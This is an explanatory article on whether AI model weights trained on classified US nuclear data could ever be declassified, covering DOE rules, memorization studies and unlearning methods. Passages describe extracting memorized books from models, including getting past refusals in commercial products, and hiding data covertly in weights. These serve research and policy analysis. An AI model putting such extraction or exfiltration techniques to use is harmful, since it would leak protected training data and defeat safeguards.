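# Could model weights trained on nuclear weapons data ever be declassified?

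## Restricted Data, model weights and what has been trained so far

Restricted Data is the legal category that covers most of what the United States keeps secret about nuclear weapons. Congress defined it in the Atomic Energy Act, and the Department of Energy (DOE) administers it. The government's weapons laboratories now want AI systems trained on their own secret files, because commercial models often do poorly on their questions. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights. If the training data included nuclear secrets, the weights must be protected like those secrets until someone with authority decides otherwise. Whether DOE could ever release the weights as unclassified, after someone had altered, rebuilt or simply reviewed them, depends partly on how neural networks store what they are trained on and partly on what a few ordinary words mean in the law.

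### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and predicts a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Large models have billions of weights or more, but these fit in ordinary computer files that anyone with access can copy.

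Training sets the weights. They usually begin as random values. A program feeds the network a batch of text, measures how badly the network predicted each next word (the "loss"), and works out for every weight which direction of change would have made the loss smaller. It then moves each weight a little in that direction. If θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss on the current batch and η for a small step size, one update is

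θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

where ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, one slope per weight. The program repeats this over the whole body of training text. A single document can nudge a great many weights at once, and each update starts from wherever the last one ended. An archivist can point to the page on which a secret stands. Nobody can point in the same way to the weights that came from a particular report, and the amount of its text that survives in them varies a good deal.

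Engineers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training in case a machine fails or later training makes the model worse. They rarely train a model from scratch, because it is far cheaper to fine-tune a finished one, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized body of data. A laboratory that wanted a model for weapons work would probably do this, and it would then have, or could get, a checkpoint from before the model was trained on any classified documents.

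### What counts as Restricted Data

DOE carries out the Act through Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The regulation defines Restricted Data (RD) as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. Data stops being RD only when DOE declassifies it or removes it from the category under section 142 of the Act.

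Read literally, that would cover much of the civilian power industry, so DOE works with presumptions. It generally treats basic physics, civilian power reactors and generic weapons effects as unclassified. It presumes that RD includes detailed designs of nuclear explosives, the critical steps in making nuclear materials, and those properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion that are useful mainly to weapon designers.

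Most other American secrets are National Security Information, which becomes classified when an official decides, under an executive order, that it needs protection. In contrast, DOE presumes that new information falling under the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the director of its Office of Classification rules on it. Such information is usually called "born classified". The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can also classify information that a private person generated without any government contract, but only in writing and with a public notice in the Federal Register.

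Suppose a model running at a weapons laboratory combines several facts from its training data into a new statement about weapon design. DOE would presume the statement to be RD as soon as it appeared on the screen, even though no document had ever contained it and no official had looked at it.

RD has three classification levels, based on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure. Top Secret is for information whose release could do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret is for information whose release could do "serious damage". Confidential, the lowest level, is for information whose release could cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". Matter containing RD never becomes unclassified automatically with age. Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) is still classified, despite its name. It is information, mostly about the military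 use of nuclear weapons, that DOE and the Department of Defense have jointly removed from the RD category because they can protect it adequately in the same way as National Security Information.

### Information and matter

DOE's rules distinguish information from matter, and a lot of confusion about "declassifying a model" comes from conflating them. Information means facts, data or knowledge. Matter is whatever carries it, such as a paper report, an email, a hard drive or a photograph. The Code of Federal Regulations defines matter to include any electronic instance of data "at rest or in transit", and any representation of information "regardless of physical form or characteristics". The definition does not mention neural networks, but it covers a weights file on a disk, which is electronic data at rest.

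The file is matter, but it is classified only if it "contains or reveals classified information", the test for all classified matter, physical or electronic. Either is enough. The fact that nobody can open a weights file and read the dimensions of a weapon component is a weak argument that the file doesn't contain them, since nobody can read an encrypted report from its stored bytes either. Even if the weights did not contain the information, "reveals" would cover most cases, because a file reveals a classified figure if a user can run the model, ask a question and get the figure back.

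Other cases are harder. A model might give no classified answer to any ordinary question, but give one after an adversary has trained it for another hour. Or it might produce the right figure among fifty guesses, with nothing to mark it as right. The definition does not make clear how much work a reader may put in before the matter no longer "reveals" the information. This question seldom comes up for paper documents, but it may well be the main one for weights, since anyone who receives a released file can keep it and work on it indefinitely.

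Anyone holding matter that may contain Restricted Data must protect it at the highest classification level and category it might contain until a qualified person has reviewed it.

"Declassification" can mean finding that information no longer warrants protection, or finding that a piece of matter no longer contains or reveals classified information. Suppose a ten-page report has one secret paragraph. If DOE decides that the fact in that paragraph is harmless, the fact is declassified, and so, after review, is any other report whose only secret was that fact. If an editor cuts the paragraph out, DOE can declassify the remaining nine and a half pages while the fact stays secret. Marking each paragraph with its own classification is meant to make this kind of cut easy, but a weights file isn't divided into paragraphs that can be marked and removed.

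### Three routes to an unclassified model

One route is for the laboratory to alter the trained model's weights until the classified knowledge is no longer recoverable, which is the aim of the techniques called unlearning. The altered model might keep whatever general skill it gained from training on classified material. But the weights still derive from Restricted Data, and somebody has to show that the Restricted Data is gone.

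Another option is to replace the weights. The laboratory sets the classified model aside and produces one in which the classified data played no part, either by training again without it or by going back to an earlier checkpoint. The history of a file is much easier to document than the absence of a fact from billions of numbers. However, the new model lacks what the old one learned from the classified data, which may have been the whole reason for training the old one. A clean history also doesn't fully settle the legal position, because DOE can classify a combination or a large compilation of facts that are each unclassified. A model built only from public sources could therefore, in principle, still need review.

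The last route is to declassify the information and leave the weights unchanged. If DOE decided that every classified fact the model could reveal no longer needed protection, the weights could be released. This is conceivable for a model trained on one narrow, ageing topic. For a model trained on a laboratory's working archive, DOE would have to clear a vast number of facts, some of them only with the Defense Department's agreement, and a single fact that stayed classified would be enough to keep the weights classified. Under DOE's rules, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, although a sufficiently credible one can prompt DOE to consider declassification.

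Changing or replacing the weights is a way to seek a finding about matter, in this case the weights themselves. Engineers can contribute a great deal to that finding, but not much to a decision to declassify the facts, which concerns information and depends on different evidence.

### Use on classified networks

Most of the news about AI and nuclear secrets is about using models, which does not by itself change their weights. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer, which it had moved to a classified network some months earlier, was running OpenAI's o3 model. Researchers from all three weapons laboratories share the machine, and the planned uses Los Alamos listed include studying how plutonium ages. The announcement described scientists running the model and did not mention anyone training it.

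The way intelligence agencies use commercial models with secret files shows the difference most clearly. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation. The agency keeps its documents in a searchable library. When an analyst types a question, software finds the relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The secrets stay in the library, and many secure systems erase the exchange when the session ends. An analyst who works on Iraq gets a library about Iraq and cannot get secrets about China from the model, because the model never received them.

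Training removes that partition. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares documents for such systems, told German that if every analyst's assistant had all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window." The loss of the partition also makes trained weights hard to release. An agency that uses retrieval can remove its secrets by disconnecting the library, but a model trained on those secrets has no separate library to disconnect.

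The Pentagon's recent change of suppliers suggests the practical value of keeping secrets out of model weights. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in May 2026 eight companies' models were approved for Pentagon networks that handle secret data. By September, the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off the models of an earlier supplier, Anthropic, after a contract dispute, according to the official in charge, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). If the department had trained Anthropic's models on its secrets, it would also have had to decide what to do with those weights and repeat the training on each replacement.

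The most recent official account from the nuclear side is also about using a model rather than training one. Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous agency within DOE that maintains the warheads. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), he described how a commercial model helped design a test vehicle, an unarmed body that measures the conditions a warhead would meet in flight. An industry team had spent most of a year loading the model onto Venado, which has no connection to outside networks. Engineers then entered specifications as input, the model generated thousands of candidate designs, and simulations on another supercomputer narrowed them down. The work is part of the Genesis Mission, the White House programme of AI for science. Williams wrote that the mission will use the government's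 "unique classified datasets", but he did not say whether models will train on them or only consult them.

### Training, planned and done

The closest thing to a public example of training is a model called Chandler. In December 2025 the three weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, announced that they had built it together as a pilot without pooling their data. They used federated learning, which Sandia Lab News explained in *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own files. After each round, the laboratories exchange their updated weights, software averages them, and every site starts the next round with the merged weights. A memorandum of understanding among the laboratories' computing executives covers how the data is managed and how the weights are transferred.

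Sandia presented this as a way for the laboratories to collaborate while "protecting each laboratory's unique data". That is true in the sense that no documents moved, but the weights may have carried information from them. The project team is evidently aware of this, since it plans further research to ensure that the model will not memorize or replicate the data. Averaging also makes any later withdrawal harder. After the first round, each laboratory is training on top of the others' contributions, so Livermore, for example, could not remove its share by subtraction. The memorandum is no precedent for declassifying anything, because an exchange among three laboratories that all do classified weapons work is very different from a release to the public.

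The laboratories have not said whether the pilot used classified data. They called the datasets unique and "not easily shareable", which fits RD but fits export-controlled or proprietary files equally well. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that paid for the work, said the agency "is going to need an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain" models on its classified datasets. The natural reading is that the pilot was a rehearsal on less sensitive material, but Hammond's remark doesn't rule out the use of classified data. insideHPC carried the same announcement in *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* and added nothing on this point.

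The agency has since acquired a place where such training could happen. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing environment, built with Amazon Web Services, that is authorized to process information up to Secret/Restricted Data. It is the first cloud approved at that level for use across the whole enterprise, and it will house NNSA's first Genesis Mission workloads. The agency listed digital engineering, simulation and data analytics among the uses but did not mention training models. Even so, Williams's remarks that day suggest that industry's progress will create pressure to train them. He said that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI and has to keep up with industry, as FedScoop reported in *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

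In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, citing a defense official who spoke on background. According to the opening of that report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, the training would take place in an accredited data center that pairs a copy of a company's model with the classified data. The department would still own the data, and company staff with clearances might see it in rare cases. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* added that the department intended to try the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

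Because the classified training would be done on a copy, the company's original model would remain unclassified throughout, and the only thing left to declassify would be what that training had added. The plan is also less similar to the nuclear case than it looks, because the report's examples, surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, are ordinarily National Security Information, to which the "born classified" presumption does not apply.

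As of October 2026, there is no public report of a language model trained on Restricted Data, or of a request to declassify one. This is only weak evidence that no such model exists, because the laboratories have the data, the computers and a stated need, and they have no duty to announce classified work.

For models that it does intend to publish, DOE checks the material before training. In July 2026 the department and Arcee AI (2026), an American developer, announced Genesis-Science-1, a scientific model whose weights anyone will be able to download. The national laboratories will contribute simulation outputs, experimental data and research software, and each item will enter the programme only after it passes DOE's release review. Reviewers will therefore be reading documents and data of a kind they already know how to judge.

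## How training stores classified text in a model's weights

Reviewers can read a document before training, but afterward they have only a file of numbers. How much of the document those numbers preserve varies widely. No public report describes a language model trained on Restricted Data, so the evidence comes from other text. Much of it comes from published novels, because dozens of copyright lawsuits now depend partly on what a model retains from its training text.

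### From a passage to a change in the weights

A maintenance report might contain the sentence "The seal on valve 417 failed at 62 degrees." Software first splits it into tokens, the words or word fragments that the model predicts one at a time. If the model gives "62" a probability of 1 per cent after "failed at", the loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. At 50 per cent, it would be about 0.7.

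After one update, the model might give "62" a probability of 1.1 per cent when it processes the same words again. One exposure usually leaves little trace, but the sentence may recur in a later report, and training may pass through the whole archive several times.

Nothing in this procedure writes "62" to a particular place. The higher probability comes from tiny changes to a great many weights acting together, and the same weights take part in predictions about other valves, other temperatures and everything else the model handles. The next batch of text moves them again for unrelated reasons. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the slopes that the program computes from successive batches, the finished weights are

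θ(final) = θ(start) − η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

Anyone with a full record could subtract the valve report's term from the sum, but the result would differ from a model trained without the report. Each batch's slopes depend on the weights at that moment, so leaving out the report would also have slightly changed every later term.

### Text, facts and skills

A model can store the text of a document and reproduce the sentence about the valve word for word. It can store a fact, so that it answers "62 degrees" when someone asks in different words at what temperature the seal failed, whether or not it can recite the sentence. It can also learn a skill, so that after training on thousands of failure reports, it may predict failure temperatures well for valves that no report mentions.

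DOE's test is whether matter contains or reveals classified information. A model that recites a classified passage does both. A model that paraphrases the passage at least reveals the classified fact, since classification applies to the information, not the wording. The test is harder to apply to skills learned from classified text. Being better at summarizing laboratory reports reveals nothing about a weapon, but a model that had learned from classified measurements how a material behaves could give good values for conditions nobody had measured. If those values fell within the definition of Restricted Data, DOE would presume them classified too.

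*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mathematically separates memorization from generalization, which is knowledge that carries over to new data. Under its definition, a model has memorized a record to the extent that access to the model lets someone write the record down in fewer bits than a good general model of such data would allow. This comparison subtracts the part that generalization explains. For example, a model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may be able to multiply, so the answer alone doesn't prove memorization.

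This distinction is useful to engineers, but classification law does not make it. The general pattern in weapons data may itself be classified, so a model that has memorized nothing in this sense could still reveal Restricted Data.

### Verbatim memorization

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, established the main trends in memorization using models that are now small and old. They gave each model the start of a passage from The Pile, the 825-gigabyte public text collection used to train the GPT-Neo models, and counted a success only if the model produced the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of successes by 19 percentage points. Success also rose steadily with the length of the prompt and the number of times a passage appeared in the training data. The largest model, with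 6 billion parameters (weights), completed 33 per cent of the passages from a 50-token prompt and 65 per cent from a 450-token prompt.

The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, so these percentages do not apply to the whole collection. Good guessing does not explain them, because GPT-2, which had trained on different text, completed about 6 per cent of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent.

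A review that uses only short questions can miss text that the model would reproduce if prompted with a long quotation. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a correct audit probably has to prompt the model with its training data. DOE's reviewers could do that, since they would have the documents, but the audit would then be classified work.

Averages over many passages can also hide the cases that matter most. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, went through 200 books one at a time with 14 models, most of which anyone can download. They slid a 100-token window along each book, used the first half of the window as the prompt, and calculated the probability that the model would produce the second half exactly. That is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens,

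p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

which shrinks very fast unless the model is nearly certain of every one. At 90 per cent each, p is only about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1 per cent. To check that this threshold didn't pick up lucky guesses, they ran the same test on a novel that came out after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached even a ten-trillionth of one per cent.

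Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 books from which the sample came. Yet extractable passages covered 96.3 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. Given a six-token prompt and chapter headings supplied by software, the model regenerated all 304 pages almost word for word (it scored 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match). It had memorized less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same training data. Coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

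A laboratory could therefore truthfully say that its model reproduces less than 1 per cent of the archive, even if the model stored one report in full. Models are most likely to memorize passages that recur. In a weapons archive, these would be the standard descriptions and tables that authors copy from one report to the next, and they may well include the most important facts. Removing duplicates before training reduces memorization, but Carlini and colleagues found that models memorized even some text that occurred only a few times.

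Companies that sell access to models train them to refuse some requests, and they add filters around them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such products in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get round this. Most of their experiments on other books yielded 10 per cent or less, and newer models have since replaced all four. The result still shows that a refusal is poor evidence about what the weights hold. Someone who received a weights file could also leave out any filter that runs outside the model.

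Courts are already considering whether memorized text is a copy inside the weights. A German court ruled that it can be, in a case against OpenAI that was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. Cooper and colleagues report that American courts have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is a derivative work of the books it memorized. Copyright law doesn't determine what is Restricted Data, but the same technical point applies to classified text. If a model produces a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, the passage must have been in the weights. Cooper and a co-author wrote in earlier work: "There is nowhere else it could be." It is therefore fair to say that the weights contain the passage, even though nobody could find it by reading the file.

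### How much a model can hold

A weights file is usually much smaller than the model's training text, so it cannot store all of that text. Morris and colleagues estimated the limit by training small models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of random tokens. Random data has no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorization. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a 64-token sequence carries 704 bits. The researchers added up how many of those bits the trained model had memorized, and increased the number of sequences until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

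For a model with 8 billion parameters, the arithmetic is

8 × 10⁹ parameters × 3.6 bits = 2.88 × 10¹⁰ bits = 3.6 gigabytes

The 3.6 gigabytes that the model could hold are compressed data. If good compression shrinks ordinary prose to about an eighth of its size, which is a rough assumption, they correspond to 28.8 gigabytes of text, or 3.5 per cent of the 825 gigabytes in The Pile. A weapons archive of 100,000 reports with 300,000 characters each would be 30 gigabytes, so on these figures the model could hold nearly all of it.

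That estimate is probably too high, because it extrapolates by a factor of 400 from the largest model in the experiment, and a commercial model that a laboratory fine-tunes has already used much of its capacity on other things. Allen-Zhu and Li, whose earlier work Morris and colleagues cite, estimated a capacity of around 2 bits per parameter. Limited capacity still offers little protection, because a secret can be tiny. A four-digit number carries about 13 bits, roughly the capacity of four parameters. A million such numbers would take up less than 2 megabytes, plus the space needed to record what each number refers to.

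In the same team's experiments on ordinary text, models reproduced training passages no more often than passages from outside the training set once the researchers had removed duplicates and made the set large enough. But a laboratory that fine-tunes a large model on its own archive would be in nearly the opposite position, with many weights and comparatively little text.

A passage can leave a trace in a model's weights even if the model fails to reproduce it. Morris and colleagues tried membership inference, which uses the model's loss on a passage to guess whether the passage was in the training data. In some cases it scored 0.97, where 0.5 is random guessing, on models from which they could extract nothing.

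### Sandia's 2019 talk on leaky models

People at the weapons laboratories have known for years that parameters can leak training data. *An Overview of Training Data Security Vulnerabilities* (Kegelmeyer, Wendt and Safta, 2019), a Sandia talk prepared for Los Alamos, put "exfiltration via model parameters" first in a list of six vulnerabilities and listed "inadvertent memorization" separately. Exfiltration here requires someone to tamper with the training code so that it hides data in the model, whereas inadvertent memorization is a by-product of ordinary training. The talk's worked example used a table of defects and a decision tree, which is far simpler than a neural network, and the slides did not discuss classified data.

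In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) introduced the idea of hiding data this way. They built a text classifier whose parameters revealed 70 per cent of its 10,000 training documents, with no loss of accuracy. In capacity measurements by Morris and colleagues, doubling the storage for each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the amount memorized in ordinary training only from 3.51 bits per parameter to 3.83. Many of the bits in a weights file evidently matter little to the model's behaviour, so they could hold hidden data, and a reviewer who only asked the model questions might never notice.

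Kegelmeyer and colleagues called their own remedies "distressingly shallow". They advised using no more parameters or numerical precision than necessary, and warned against trusting other people's code or using networks that others had trained. Their slide on inspecting the finished model reads "Good luck; tools are scarce". A laboratory that fine-tunes a commercial model goes against much of their advice.

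### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and five hidden cities, identified only by meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They used about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, added noise to the distances, and left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres so that a near neighbour could not reveal the answer. When asked to identify the hidden cities, with none of the distances in the prompt, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average.

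In another task, each training example showed flips of a biased coin. For 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the researchers could correctly tell from the trained model's answers whether the coin had come up heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling those two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 examples, so training must have pooled evidence from many of them. GPT-3.5 did worse on all the tasks when the researchers put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead. That suggests that the inference took place during training and left the answer in the weights.

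The effect was unreliable. The models failed on some of the more complicated mathematical functions, for example, and Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. However, GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given, and both models are now old, so their judgement is a weak guide to current models.

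Cutting the classified paragraphs out of a laboratory's reports before training may not keep their contents out of the model, because the remaining measurements and cross-references might still imply what the paragraphs said. DOE can classify a compilation of unclassified facts partly because human readers could make the same kind of inference. For the same reason, a list of the documents that state a secret may omit some of the documents the model learned it from.

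### Looking for a fact in the weights

If researchers could find the weights that hold a particular fact, a laboratory might be able to remove it. Meng and colleagues developed a way to look for them called causal tracing. They give the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in", but add random noise to the word "Paris" so that the model can no longer answer. They then copy in the internal signals from an undisturbed run, a few layers at a time, to see which layers restore the right answer. They used the results to decide where to apply ROME, their method for overwriting one fact with another, and ROME works well.

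In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing explained that success. For 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, they compared how strongly tracing linked each fact to a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked, and found almost no connection. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised the figure only to 94.8. At every layer they tested except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the greatest possible effect, although tracing results often suggested that the fact was stored elsewhere.

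Facts may still have specific locations in a model, since Hase and colleagues concentrated on one way of looking for them and a better one may exist. But if an edit in one part of the model can override a fact that seems to be stored in another, a model that has stopped giving a classified answer may still contain it. Their result therefore gives a laboratory less reason to conclude that the answer is gone when the model stops giving it. It also means that developers of unlearning methods have to work without reliably knowing where the information they are trying to remove is stored.

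## What unlearning algorithms change in a trained model

In most unlearning algorithms, an engineer specifies how the model should behave on certain texts, and further training determines which weights change to produce that behaviour. Researchers call this approximate unlearning, to distinguish it from exact unlearning, which produces a model without using the unwanted data at all.

An approximate method starts from the trained weights, a forget set of texts whose influence should be removed, and usually a retain set of texts on which the model should perform as well as before. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set. A model that had never read the report on valve 417 would probably still give a plausible temperature if asked, so a model that answers with nonsense has not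 met this goal, even though it no longer gives the figure of 62 degrees.

Most methods try to make the following sum as small as possible:

ℓ_f(θ) + λ ℓ_r(θ)

Here θ is the weights, ℓ_f penalizes remaining knowledge of the forget set, ℓ_r penalizes lost performance on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of ℓ_r relative to ℓ_f. The methods differ mainly in how they define ℓ_f.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

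Gradient ascent runs training backwards, moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set:

θ(new) = θ(old) + η ∇L_f(θ(old))

where L_f is the usual prediction loss on a batch of forget text and η is the step size. This only roughly reverses the original training, because the slopes now come from weights that have since moved.

The loss also has no upper limit. Each time the model's probability for "62" falls to a hundredth of what it was, the loss rises by about 4.6. The algorithm therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the model uses those same weights for everything else it does. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and it began to produce gibberish. Its resemblance to a properly retrained model improved for a few steps and then collapsed too. Engineers can stop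 the algorithm early, but the best time to stop varied from case to case without any clear pattern.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a remedy. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a piece of forget text, divided by the probability that the model gave it before unlearning began. The NPO penalty is

ℓ_f = (2/β) × the average over the forget set of ln(1 + r^β)

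where β is a positive constant. Each example's push on the weights then equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and gradient ascent and NPO make the same update. If β is 1 and the text has become a hundred times less likely, w is about 0.02 and NPO has almost stopped pushing its probability down. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO.

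They tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. For forgetting 10 per cent, NPO with a retain penalty was the only method that kept the model useful and also passed a test of whether it resembled a retrained model. Passing meant a p-value above 0.05, so the test found no clear difference between the two models, though one could still exist.

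### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. It minimizes

average over forget text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x) is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the model processes text x, and h₀(x) is the same list before unlearning. The direction u is random and stays fixed, c sets how far to push along it, and α weights the second term. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance. Hazardous text then reaches the later layers as something close to noise, while other text passes through much as before.

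RMU comes from the team that built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) first described a set of 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The version in conference proceedings later that year had 3,668. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of the dangerous material, so that publishing them would not help an attacker much.

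WMDP has no nuclear questions, so its scores are only indirect evidence about a model's nuclear knowledge. The questions were probably left out because the benchmark had to be public. Li and colleagues removed every question that an expert flagged as sensitive and had lawyers check the benchmark against export controls. Writers with security clearances could not have published questions that tested real weapon design, and writers without them would have had to guess where classified information began.

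Li and colleagues' first version of their method, called CUT, had the same two terms as RMU but took its direction from the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a hazardous topic and "You are an expert at" it. They reported these percentages of correct answers, where guessing would score 25. MMLU is a broad academic test.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
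|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The unlearning algorithm CUT reduced scores on hazardous knowledge almost to the level of guessing, while general ability fell by 1.5 points on the smaller model and 3.9 on the larger. CUT changed weights in only three layers, so most of the weights a reviewer received would be identical to those in the classified original.

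### Methods that specify only what to keep

A forget set has to anticipate everything that should go. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, tried to do without one. Their method has the model generate text of its own, trains it to make every next word equally likely on that text, and at the same time trains it normally on a retain set:

λ × average over the model's own text of ln p(x) + (1 − λ) × average over retain text of −ln p(x)

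where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x, and λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two aims.

They preserved either medicine or mathematics and let the model lose everything else. In a 7-billion-parameter model that kept medicine, the success rate of disguised harmful requests fell from 29.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while the average score on medical questions fell only from 50.6 per cent to 47.5 per cent. Unlearning from a list of 40,000 harmful examples, with the same medical training, left the success rate at 42.1 per cent.

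The method would appeal to a weapons laboratory because nobody has to list the secrets. But the 40,000 or so passages that the model generates might all omit a rarely mentioned fact, and the experiments measured harmful answers, not whether the model had lost particular facts. Sasaki and colleagues themselves describe the method as less suited to general-purpose models. It would work best if the laboratory wanted to release a narrow tool and could say exactly what the tool was for.

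### How the methods compare in 2026

Multiple-choice scores overstate how well these methods work. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared twelve methods on the biology part of WMDP, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Besides giving the multiple-choice test, they had each model answer in its own words, and a second model judged whether the reply contained the correct answer.

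The original model answered correctly 70 per cent of the time. After RMU it still did so 16 per cent of the time, although its multiple-choice score was 27 per cent, close to guessing. ELM, one of the methods that train a model to respond like a novice, left the rate of correct answers at 38 per cent. NPO reduced it to 2 per cent, but partly by damaging the model's ability to write. When asked about the risks of obtaining virus particles, the NPO model repeated one meaningless string. Its MMLU score was 46 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the RMU model.

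Fan and colleagues found much the same trade-off on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model. After unlearning with NPO, the model scored zero on school mathematics problems. With RMU it kept 90 per cent accuracy on them, but it still answered 34 per cent of the open biosecurity questions correctly. That result is more worrying because Fan and colleagues ranked RMU as the best of the twelve methods at balancing forgetting against usefulness. A declassification reviewer could hardly accept a model that still answered a third of questions about classified information correctly.

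Researchers continue to publish new methods, usually claiming a modest improvement on RMU. A typical example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), reports lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly higher MMLU scores on two models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The largest model in any of these experiments had 34 billion parameters, so estimates of how well the methods would work on a leading commercial model rely largely on extrapolation.

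### A forget set that is itself classified

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all process the forget set during training. If that set consists of Restricted Data, cleared staff have to do the work on computers approved for Restricted Data, and every intermediate copy of the weights stays classified, as do the test questions and the model's answers. The retain-only method has the same problem, because it uses text the model generates about its own knowledge, and if the model was trained on weapons reports, that text may well be classified too.

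The lack of outside scrutiny is probably a bigger problem than finding a suitable computer, now that NNSA has a cloud environment for such data. Fan and colleagues could show the limits of multiple-choice testing because the benchmark, methods and models were all public. Nobody without clearance could repeat a laboratory's test on its own secrets, so the laboratory would need a second cleared team with the time and incentive to prove the first one wrong.

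A laboratory might try to avoid the problem by unlearning from public documents on neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues found some support for this. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and accuracy on these fell roughly in line with accuracy on the public ones. But the laboratory would still need the classified questions to check the result, and its choice of public documents could hint at what it was trying to hide.

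### The neighbouring physics

A network has no internal boundary that matches DOE's line between basic physics and weapon design. Suppose it has learned how a metal behaves under pressure, partly from published measurements and partly from classified ones at higher pressures. It probably doesn't store what it learned from the classified measurements in a separate group of weights. Unlearning everything about the metal's behavior under pressure would remove public physics too, but a model that keeps the published part may still be able to extrapolate to the higher pressures.

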